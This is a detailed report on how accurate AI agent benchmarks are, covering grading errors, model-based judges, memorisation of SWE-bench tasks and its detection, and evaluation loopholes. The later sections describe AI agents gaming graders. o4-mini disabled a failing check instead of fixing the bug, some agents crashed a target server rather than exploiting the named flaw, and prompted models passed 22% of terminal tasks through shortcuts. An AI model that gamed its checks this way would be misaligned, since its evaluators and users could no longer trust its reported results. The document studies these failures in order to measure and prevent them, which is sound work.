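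The audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 WorkArena failures, although the evidence for one run was unclear. WorkArena's tasks use ServiceNow's business software, and its grader checks named fields in particular records. A correct result can take fewer forms there than in a written answer, which probably explains much of the difference. But with only 24 runs, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. The plausible range is roughly 10% to 42% for WebArena and 10% to 29% for OSWorld. The audit gives some reason to trust WorkArena's failure verdicts more than WebArena's, but it doesn't show which of WebArena and OSWorld is more reliable.

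The reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that both models and both groups of people reviewed, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for this disagreement. Access to screenshots also affected the reviews, with GPT-5.5 finding 14 false negatives when it had them and 8 when it didn't.

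Because the audit covered no recorded successes, it can't show whether the benchmarks' scores were too low overall.

### The WebArena-Lite audit

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed failures on a smaller, 165-task version of WebArena. They ran GPT-5.5 in four settings, which differed in the step limit and in whether the model received written guidance on how to do similar tasks. In all four, software kept notes on the model's progress. The reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met every requirement and a fault in the grader explained the rejection.

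| Step limit | Written guidance | Successes before review | Successes after review | Share of failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 49 | 58 | 7.8% |
| 15 | Yes | 49 | 61 | 10.3% |
| 25 | No | 43 | 57 | 11.5% |
| 25 | Yes | 51 | 63 | 10.5% |

In the best setting, the number of successes rose from 51 to 63. The grader had recorded 114 failures, so the 12 false negatives were 10.5% of the failures. As a share of all 165 tasks, they added 7.3 percentage points to the score, which rose from 30.9% to 38.2%. The two figures are related by a simple formula:

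points added = share of failures overturned × failure rate

The agent was recorded as failing 69.1% of the tasks, and 10.5% of those failures were grading errors, so correcting them would raise its score by 7.3 points (10.5% × 69.1%). With the same error rate, an agent that failed only 10% of the tasks would gain about one point. The 10.5% is the figure to compare with Dong and colleagues' 21.7% for WebArena, because both are shares of recorded failures. Given how small the samples are, the two results are compatible.

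Grading errors also distorted a comparison between settings. Without guidance, GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse when it had more steps, with successes falling from 49 to 43. After review, the totals were 58 and 57, so grading errors caused nearly all of the apparent drop.

Like the audit of 150 failures, this review could only raise scores, because nobody checked whether the 51 passing runs deserved to pass. The corrected total of 63 accounts for false negatives but not false positives, so it may not be the number of tasks the agent completed.

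### Checking successes as well

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs from four agents on five web benchmarks, including both runs that the official graders had accepted and runs they had rejected. They then compared the labels with the verdicts of these rule-based graders. The graders' *precision*, the share of accepted runs that were really successful, was 83.8%. Their *recall*, the share of successful runs that they accepted, was only 55.9%.

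Together these figures give the net effect on the score:

reported successes ÷ true successes = recall ÷ precision = 0.559 ÷ 0.838 ≈ 0.67

The graders reported about two thirds as many successes as the experts did, because they wrongly rejected more runs than they wrongly accepted. The errors affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, the official graders ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, by 29.5% to 25.6%, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher, by 42.3% to 33.3%.

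Correcting the WebArena-Lite score for both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted runs might leave it almost unchanged. On WebArena, the official graders' precision was 79.0%, so about 21% of the runs they accepted were wrong. At that rate, about 11 of the 51 accepted runs in Gan and colleagues' best setting would be false positives. Removing them from the corrected total would leave 52 successes. A review of failures alone could therefore miss many grading errors, although the rate comes from older agents and may not apply to GPT-5.5.

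Expert labels are also open to dispute. Using their own guidelines, Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that Lù's experts had labelled successful and rejected eight. A second annotator of Lù's WebArena runs agreed with the first in 89.3% of cases. If people agree only that often, 90% agreement between a grader and one set of labels may be about the highest a study can measure.

### Language models as judges

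A model judge doesn't need a separate script for each task and can recognise an answer in any wording. It can also assess tasks on live websites, where the correct result may change from day to day. But it often must rely on incomplete evidence, some of which the agent itself wrote.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and none had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge that did not see the screenshots accepted the run.

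Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, found that false claims in agents' final replies misled the judge of WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark on live websites. Their own judge, WebJudge, ignores the reply and works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the key requirements of the task.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, keeping the most relevant.
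3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, based on the task, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

When it used OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human graders on 85.7% of runs. The success rates it gave six agents differed from the human figures by 3.8 percentage points on average. The difference was larger for Claude Computer Use 3.7, which had a success rate of 56.3% according to human graders and 47.3% according to WebJudge. For OpenAI's Operator, the figures were 61.3% and 58.3%. WebJudge therefore ranked these two agents correctly but more than doubled the gap between them.

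A judge's false positives and false negatives partly cancel out in the success rate, as they do with unit tests. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a similar judge on 150 runs and found 7 false positives and 14 false negatives, so 14% of the verdicts were wrong but the success rate was off by only 4.7 points.

Using a stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rosset and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 140 runs:

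| Judge | Model | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

With GPT-5.2, the two older judges accepted far fewer failed runs but rejected many more successful ones. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it sees the run, then chooses relevant screenshots for each one. It almost never accepted a failed run but still rejected about a third of the successful ones. The researchers had used these 140 runs to develop it. On 106 runs that outside annotators labelled, it accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes.

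The choice of judge can change a published score by a lot. An agent built on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% under WebVoyager's judge and 71.0% under the Universal Verifier. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because WebVoyager's judge accepts many failed runs, but it may be somewhat too low because the Universal Verifier is strict.

Judges have similar problems with phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 combinations of judging method and model with human labels on 931 runs. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places in the rankings. Among the runs that nearly every method misjudged, most errors with GPT-5-mini were successful runs that the judges rejected, while nearly all errors with Qwen2.5-VL were failed runs that they accepted. A simple judge that saw 48 screenshots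 from across the run did about as well as most of the elaborate systems, or better.

Some recent judges have done much better. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three people rescored desktop runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of 480 runs the judge had accepted, they rated 475 as full successes and five as partial successes. Of 480 it had rejected, they rated 25 (5.2%) as full successes. These results come from the judge's own benchmark of 16 applications, so a developer using the judge elsewhere would need to check it again.

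A judge with moderate errors may still be good enough to compare two versions of one agent. In *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), a memory system's gain on WebVoyager was 15.52 percentage points when scored by a judge and 15.53 when scored by three people who did not know which version they were scoring. The judge's errors largely cancelled out because they affected both versions similarly. They would not cancel if, for example, one version wrote more confident replies and the judge scored it too highly as a result.

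Scripts are not always more accurate than model judges. *SCALECUA* (2026) compared executable checks for automatically generated desktop tasks with expert reviewers' judgments. The checks and the reviewers agreed on 82.5% of 160 runs, and on 78.0% of those from OSWorld. Scripts give the same result each time, but they still need testing on unusual correct solutions and plausible wrong ones.

### Full completion or partial credit

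Whichever grader a benchmark uses, its designers have to decide how to score a run that completed part of the task. Rosset and colleagues report two results. The *outcome* is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The *process score* measures how well the agent carried out each part:

process score = points earned ÷ points available

The Universal Verifier's process score counts only the criteria that apply. If a customer wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are unavailable, the criterion for ordinary blueberries isn't counted when the shop has organic ones. The score also doesn't penalise the agent for obstacles it can't control, such as a sold-out product. For a GPT-5 agent on Online-Mind2Web, the live-web benchmark that Xue and colleagues built, the verifier marked 64.9% of runs successful on process but only 48.6% on outcome.

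Partial credit depends heavily on how the task's author divides the work into checkpoints. Suppose the cereal task had four equal checkpoints: find the right category, choose the right box, put it in the cart and pay. The agent that never paid would earn 75%. With two more checkpoints for opening the shop and logging in, the same run would earn 83%. Overlapping checkpoints can lower the score instead, because an agent that chooses one wrong product may lose points for the name, the price and the contents of the cart.

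An agent's score also depends on when its progress is measured. Gan and colleagues calculated progress after every step as the share of subgoals the agent had met. Progress can fall if the agent leaves a correct page or overwrites a valid entry, so a score based on the highest progress reached can exceed one based on the final state.

Grading on full completion avoids these choices about weights. It also protects well against false positives, since an incomplete run passes only if the grader misses every fault. If a run has three faults and the grader has an independent 10% chance of missing each, the run has a 0.1% chance of passing.

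Scoring only full completion magnifies false negatives. If each of the 27 or so checkpoints in an OSWorld 2.0 task had an independent 1% chance of rejecting correct work, a perfect run would have a 24% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.24). Its partial-credit score would fall by only 1% on average. A benchmark that requires every item on a long checklist therefore needs very accurate checks, or its score will be much too low for agents that do the work correctly.

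## Contamination and leaked answers

Even a perfect grader would pass an agent that had copied the correct answer. Every SWE-bench task comes from a bug that programmers fixed publicly on GitHub, so a model may have been trained on the fix, its tests and the discussion around them.

*Contamination* means that a model was exposed to a benchmark's tasks or solutions before the test, usually in its training data. An agent can also find an answer during the test by searching the web or looking through material that the benchmark's makers left in the environment. Some writers call all three contamination, but each leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

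Contamination is hardest to detect when the model memorized the answer during training, because the trajectory ends in a correct patch and may not show whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

Web searches appear in an agent's trajectory, so testers can check them for leaked answers. Anthropic did this when it tested its model Claude Mythos Preview, with search tools switched on, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. It blocked websites known to discuss the questions. Another model then read every transcript for signs that the agent had found answers on such a site, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. Testers of browser agents have a harder job because, as Dong and colleagues point out, looking things up on the live web is part of the ability under test. They need to let an agent search for a museum's opening hours, for example, while keeping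 it from finding a copy of the benchmark's answer key.

Leftover material is mostly a problem for coding tasks. To set up a task, the benchmark's makers restore the repository to its state before the fix, but if they don't also delete the later versions of the code, the agent can read the fix in them. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that the public containers for SWE-Bench Pro had this fault, and that it raised the pass rates of the affected models by up to 6.9%. With their own harness, they matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 comparisons, and four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-Bench Pro. That pattern is consistent with the leak having raised some published scores, although differences between harnesses could also explain it.

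Sometimes the answer is in the task itself, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues that found the solution in the issue's text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches. A suggested fix makes the task easier than it looks, though an agent that uses one given in its instructions isn't relying on a leak.

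### Remembering a fix and knowing a project

One SWE-bench task concerns a Django bug that allowed usernames to end with a line break. A programmer who has used Django for years would know roughly where the code that checks usernames is and go straight there, which is a legitimate skill that companies hire for. A model that had seen the patch could also go straight there, and could reproduce the fix from memory.

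A useful test for leaked answers is whether a programmer could have known the same thing on the day the user reported the bug. The programmer could have known the code, the documentation and the project's habits at that time, but not the name that maintainers later chose for a new function. A model trained after the fix may know that name even if it never saw the benchmark, because the fix became part of the project and its documentation.

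Even when no answers have leaked, an agent's familiarity with a codebase limits how far its score generalizes. An agent that does well because of its familiarity with Django may do worse on code that was not in its training data.

### OpenAI's memory probe

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Its main example is django-14725, which concerns web forms that let people edit existing records without adding new ones. The tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." Django did add it in version 4.1. GPT-5.2 also wrote that the code it was given might be older than the setting, and that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

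OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, ordinary documentation that a Django programmer today could also know. But the "edit_only" setting didn't exist at the point in the project's history where the task begins, so the model was using information from after that point. This evidence is unusually direct because the model recalled the detail while solving the task. OpenAI did not publish similar evidence for the other near-impossible tasks.

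To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's number, description, gold patch and tests. Over up to 15 turns, it could change its questions, the model's general instructions and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the questioned model had revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might give them away, another judge checked the strongest cases for hints that revealed too much.

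All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of the username task, django-11099. It described the bug, named the file and the line, and gave the correct change, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns. Nothing in the question pointed to any of this, so it is the most convincing example.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It wrote the two lines that the human fix added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines too early, before Django looks for a username supplied under another name. A site that identifies people by email address could then have refused valid logins.
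- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy word for word. These are lines that the fix deleted, so any agent working on the task could read them in the codebase, and the question had already described the change. The example shows that the model had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it remembered the fix.

OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model recalled, so the probe proves that some contamination exists but does not show how much it adds to a score. A model that revealed nothing in 15 turns might still have memorized a task, since a different question could have brought it out.

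### How much models remember

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models recall of benchmark tasks. They split each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and gave the model the task's number and a few of the pieces. They then revealed more each round and checked each reply for facts that the model had not yet received. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and recalled specific parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

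The higher figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which a model familiar with the project might do without having seen the fix. The lower figure is better evidence of remembered solutions. Neither is the number of points that memory adds to a score, because a model might have solved many of those tasks anyway. If a model remembers a share *c* of the tasks well enough to pass them, and would have passed a share *p* of these without help, then

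points added = c × (1 − p)

With c = 18% and p = 70%, memory adds 5.4 points.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The model scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% without tools or extended thinking, but some of the transcripts from the second test were long and showed it working out the answer. Among short transcripts, 15.1% of the answers were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. If the model remembered 15.1% of all the answers and got all of those questions right when it had search tools, its score on the rest would be (86.9 − 15.1) ÷ (100 − 15.1) = 84.6%, so memory would have added 2.3 points to its overall score. The 15.1% isn't a strict limit, because a half-remembered answer might help only when the model can compare it with search results.

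A different approach is to compare the benchmark with similar tasks that the model is less likely to have seen. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models an issue and its project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing.

| Source of the issues | Correct files |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50–68% |
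| Seven other popular projects | Up to 53% |

The models did worse on newer issues from the same projects than on Verified, which suggests that they remembered particular tasks. They also did worse on other projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch, which suggests that they knew the SWE-bench projects unusually well too. The pattern remained when the researchers removed issues that mentioned a file path.

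There are other explanations, though. OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified issues partly for their clarity, and the right file is easier to name when the issue is clear. Most of the newer issues were written after SWE-bench was compiled, but not necessarily after the models were trained, so the models may have seen some of those too. A fair comparison of tasks from before and after a training cutoff needs both sets to be equally difficult, which is hard to arrange. A comparison with unfamiliar projects has the same problem, and it also can't separate memory of fixes from knowledge of the projects.

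In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked models to write them again. They measured how many five-token sequences in the output also appeared in the real solution. The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. This is better evidence that models remembered specific solutions, because general knowledge of Django or SymPy should have helped with the newer issues too.

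Without describing the bug, the researchers also showed models the code just before it and had them continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some of these passages may be short or predictable enough that a good programmer would write the same thing. The researchers ran this test only on Verified, so these rates can't be compared with rates on unseen tasks.

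### Disguising the code

If a model depends on familiar code, changing how the code looks should lower its score. Chen and colleagues rewrote the issue, renamed the project's files and functions (Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", for example), reordered functions, and rephrased the code near the bug without changing what it does. They kept the bug and the tests the same.

| Model | Original | Renamed only | Fully disguised |
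|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's results cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, which may be why its score fell the most. Rewriting only the issue changed almost nothing, so paraphrasing the questions may not be enough to fix a contaminated benchmark.

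Much of the drop probably comes from agents losing their familiarity with the project rather than their memory of the solutions. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times. The researchers analysed two models' extra actions in detail and found that more than 80% involved finding and reading code.

The disguise might also make the tasks harder for every model, since "LedgerSuite" is a poor name for a database query. To check this, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 newer tasks that it could not have seen in training. It solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise doesn't make the tasks harder, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If the score had dropped by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and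 random variation could easily hide a difference that small.

Testers can also compare an agent's finished patch with the gold patch. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, a Claude model estimates the probability that each patch was memorised. It looks for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignores similarities that any competent programmer would produce. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes restructuring code and writing tests, found little similarity between its agents' successful solutions and the originals, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. Such a comparison can find copying, but it would miss a model that has memorised one crucial name, such as "edit_only", and writes its own code around it.

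### Scores above the supposed limit

If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified can't be solved without inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most 83.6%. Digital Applied (2026) lists later scores well above this limit, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, and says the testing company Vals AI got the same result for Fable 5. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had expected scores to level off well below 100% and had been unsure that 93.9% was possible.

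A score of 95.0% means that Fable 5 passed 475 of the 500 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones, or about 70%. This does not prove that the model had memorised them, because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and some may have been only extremely difficult.

Some of these tasks were probably just hard. In the SymPy task, for example, a thorough agent might notice that the function fails on composite numbers and extend it without being asked. Even o3, whose inconsistent results led OpenAI to audit these tasks, may have solved some of them occasionally. Later models are much stronger.

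Good guesses could account for others. The Pylint tests import "get_annotation" on the same line as "get_visibility", and an agent that follows this naming pattern could choose the required name without having seen it. OpenAI accepts that some models might do this, but guessing would have to work often. In OpenAI's audit, 49 of the 82 tasks had tests that required an unstated detail of the human fix. Even if Fable 5 passed all 33 of the others, it must have matched the unstated detail in at least 24 of the 49. Programming skill helps an agent guess such details only when the project's code suggests the right choice.

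Memory is therefore probably part of the explanation, especially since all three models in OpenAI's probe recalled some of the benchmark, but we can't tell from the total how large a part. Recall is documented for one of GPT-5.2's 31 near-impossible successes, and there is no comparable task-by-task evidence for Fable 5. OpenAI's reviewers may also have mistaken some sound tasks for faulty ones.

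A tester could help distinguish guessing from memory by changing the hidden requirement to an equally natural one, so that the Pylint tests expected "read_annotation" instead. An agent that guesses would sometimes choose the new name, while one that relies on memory would keep writing the old one. OpenAI has not published its list of faulty tasks, so outside researchers would first have to repeat the audit.

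### Why the argument is weaker for SWE-Bench Pro

The same reasoning seems to apply to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's agents and researcher judged 200 of its public tasks broken, and the best model must have passed at least 56 of them.

But some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro make tasks easier. By OpenAI's count, about 30 of the 200 broken tasks were faulty mainly because their tests checked too little, and an agent can pass these without remembering the answer. If the best model passed all 30, it needed to pass only 26 of the other 170, or about 15%, to reach its score. The same calculation on the figures from the engineers' separate review gives 20%. A model could plausibly pass either share by guessing, whereas Fable 5 would have had to pass about 70% of the faulty tasks in Verified.

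OpenAI also found direct evidence of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less than in SWE-bench Verified. The few cases it found were all milder, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI ran these probes before February 2026, and later models may have seen more of the benchmark. Ganhotra reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it added a note to the model's score saying that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation.

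### Newly dated tasks

A model can't have trained on a bug report that didn't exist when its training ended. For this reason, *SWE-rebench* uses an automatic system to collect recent issues and fixes from GitHub. The paper describes a first collection of more than 21,000 Python tasks. A smaller set for comparing models receives new tasks each month and had 860 by June 2026, according to *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026). SWE-bench-Live also adds new issues over time.

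The price of freshness is small monthly sets. These are some results from early 2026, as given by AI-Radar for January and by AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* update for February:

| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |

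Every model's score rose by at least 13 points, and GLM-5's rose by more than 20. The models probably didn't change this much in a month, but the tasks were different, and SWE-rebench had replaced its 80-step limit with a limit on how much text the model could handle. A score from a dated set therefore means little without the month and the settings. Even within one month, a score of 65.3% on 57 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 76%.

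AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* takes the same update as a sign that contamination raised some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, because the six best models were within 1.3 points of one another there but nearly six points apart on the fresh tasks. But six points is only three or four of the 57 fresh tasks, and scores also cluster when most models fail the same faulty tasks, even if no model has memorised the others. Fresh tasks also don't always change the ranking. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Flash slightly outperformed the larger Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-rebench, as it had in Google's own results on Verified.

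New tasks can also become contaminated over time. An issue from March 2026 is a fair task for a model whose training ended in February, but perhaps not for its successor. An agent with internet access may still find the merged fix during the run, however recent the issue is. Because software collects the new tasks automatically, they can have the same unfair tests and vague descriptions as older ones.

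### Keeping answers away from models

Keeping tasks private makes it less likely that models train on the answers. OpenAI recommends unpublished tasks written by experts, and Scale AI keeps two of the three parts of SWE-Bench Pro private. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks. OpenAI found broken tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them, and nobody outside Scale AI can check whether the private parts are any better. Ganhotra makes a similar complaint about company benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without revealing the tasks or how it had vetted them.

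Private tasks can still leak through use, because testing a model on a company's servers requires sending the tasks to those servers. Dong and colleagues warn that test logs can end up in later training data, and that a company's internal search system may contain the answers its agent is supposed to work out.

Makers of public benchmarks can add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, to every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. This works for complete copies of the benchmark, but not for the original pull request on GitHub or a blog post that quotes the task without the string. It also depends on every developer applying the filter. Putting the files behind a password, as OpenAI suggests, keeps web crawlers from collecting those files, but they can still collect the pull request and the blog post.

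Deng and colleagues took SWE-Bench Pro's open-source tasks from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. They hoped this would legally deter AI companies from including the code in their training data. The signs of memorisation that OpenAI found suggest that the deterrent did not work completely. The licence also doesn't prevent a model from learning about a fix from release notes or a discussion.

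Answers that reach an agent during the test are easier to block. A benchmark that hosts its own websites can restrict the agent to a list of approved addresses, and the makers of a coding benchmark can delete a project's later history before the run. But some set-ups need internet access. *SWE Atlas*, for example, had to allow it so that its agents could run on cloud machines. In that case, a tester has to read the trajectories for signs of copied answers, as Anthropic did.

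Developers can also report how a score changes when they remove suspect tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems and that the model still led Opus 4.6 without them. But two models from the same company may have memorized the same solutions, so the lead doesn't show that either score is accurate. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* criticizes Anthropic for still publishing a score of 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro without naming the flagged problems or giving the score on the rest.

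## Passing without doing the task

An agent that copies a leaked fix still submits a working patch, but agents can also pass without doing what the user asked. A *shortcut* is a run that passes this way because the agent used a gap in the grader or the environment instead of attempting the work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found an example in its records of SWE-bench Verified runs. A check was failing because some keys and values overlapped, and the fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini switched off the check instead, and its patch passed the tests even though the duplicates remained.

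Two other kinds of run are easy to confuse with shortcuts. In one, an honest attempt is incomplete but passes because the tests check too little. The Seaborn patch, for example, solved only part of the user's problem because it handled some patterns of missing data but not others. In the other, the agent does everything the user asked by a method the designer didn't anticipate, and a fair grader has to pass it.

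A trajectory usually shows whether the agent attempted the work, but not why it acted as it did. o4-mini may have mistaken the check for the bug. CAISI's *Background* to these examples argues that the reason doesn't matter for measurement, because a solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose makes the score misleading and disadvantages models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

### Editing files when the test is about the interface

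Suppose a task is meant to test whether an agent can use a word processor's menus, and it asks the agent to add page numbers to a document. Instead of using the menus, the agent writes a short program that adds them by editing the document's file. The user has what they asked for, so this isn't a shortcut as defined above. But the pass is no evidence that the agent can use menus, so the task lacks task validity as a test of that skill.

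Agents often pass OSWorld tasks by running code instead of working from the screen, and the grader accepts either method. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download packages for editing spreadsheets even when its harness included no tool for running code. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents on OSWorld-Verified without adding any special system for controlling the screen. One of them, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 54.0% of the tasks, or 71.8% after an audit of the results. GPT-5.5 scores 78.7% when it works from the screen. At least half of the tasks therefore don't require an agent to work from the screen.

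A benchmark maker who wants to test how agents use an interface can forbid them to edit the finished files directly. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to two kinds of agent on 440 desktop tasks. One kind could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and the other could use only a set of commands for each application. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%. When the researchers used their knowledge of the graders to add missing commands, the command agent passed 69.3%, so its score depended heavily on which commands it was given. The researchers relied on instructions to enforce the rule against direct edits, so a tester who copies this design should check that the agents obeyed.

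Another solution is to build tasks that need both commands and the screen. In one task from *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to play a desktop game to locate a bug, then correct the game's source code. *WeaveBench* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 33.3% of 114 such tasks when it could use both. No model tested passed more than 3.5% with commands alone or 1.8% with the screen alone. The 1.8% overstates how much the tasks depend on commands, because the screenshots filled the models' working memory before the tasks ended.

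### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions for a valid benchmark into a list of checks. They began with 78 benchmarks that major AI companies had used or that had won academic awards, and narrowed these to 17 popular agent benchmarks. From these they collected good practices and known faults, then added advice from fields such as software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks. The resulting *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* has three parts:

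- *Task validity* has 10 checks, such as whether the agent can reach the answers and whether anything remains in the environment from an earlier run.
- *Outcome validity* has 20 checks, though only those for a benchmark's own type of grader apply. One asks whether a state check would notice unwanted changes.
- *Reporting* has 13 checks, such as whether the makers estimate the effect of known flaws and give margins of error.

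Zhu and colleagues assessed ten open-source benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. A benchmark was counted in a category if it failed even one check there, so the totals don't show how serious the faults were. For example, the only task-validity fault in MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, is that its instructions don't state the versions of tools such as Python.

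τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some customers make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. On many of these tasks, the grader checked only that the database had not changed, so an agent that returned an empty response passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. It must have failed some tasks that the do-nothing agent passed, probably by making changes it should have refused. So these tasks do test restraint. A benchmark maker could keep them but require the agent to look up the ticket and explain its refusal.

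WebArena accepted answers padded with irrelevant content, and its model judge accepted empty replies to some impossible tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. WebArena's strict text matching also rejected many correct answers, so its scores were not necessarily too high overall.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, left its tests where agents could change them, so an agent could score 100% without completing a job. This is the worst case, not an estimate of how much the flaw inflated any published score.

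Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. One check looked for signs of an attack in a log without establishing that the attack had worked. Another counted contact with a particular server as proof of a break-in, although the agent could contact that server directly. The repairs cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, so a reported success rate of 50% would fall to about 17%.

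### How often agents take shortcuts

A loophole affects published scores only if agents use it. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that in CAISI's past tests, agents passed by gaming the grader in at least 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified runs and at least 4.8% of runs on a private version of CVE-Bench. In the CVE-Bench cases, the agents knocked the target server offline without exploiting the flaw named in the task. All five SWE-bench cases came from o4-mini, so the minimum rate was about 1% for that model and zero for the other four.

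*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) measured how many tasks an agent can pass without solving them if it tries. The researchers told three leading models to look for such shortcuts in 1,860 terminal tasks, but did not show them the graders' code. At least one model succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A model judge decided which passes were shortcuts, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 49 environments they checked by hand.

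The 22% is a share of tasks, from models that were told to cheat, whereas CAISI's rates are shares of runs on different benchmarks, by agents that were not told to cheat. The gap between the two kinds of figure could narrow as models improve. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that developers increasingly train models on tasks that resemble benchmark tasks. If a training task has a faulty grader, the training can reward a model for exploiting the fault.

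### Testing with agents that have no skill

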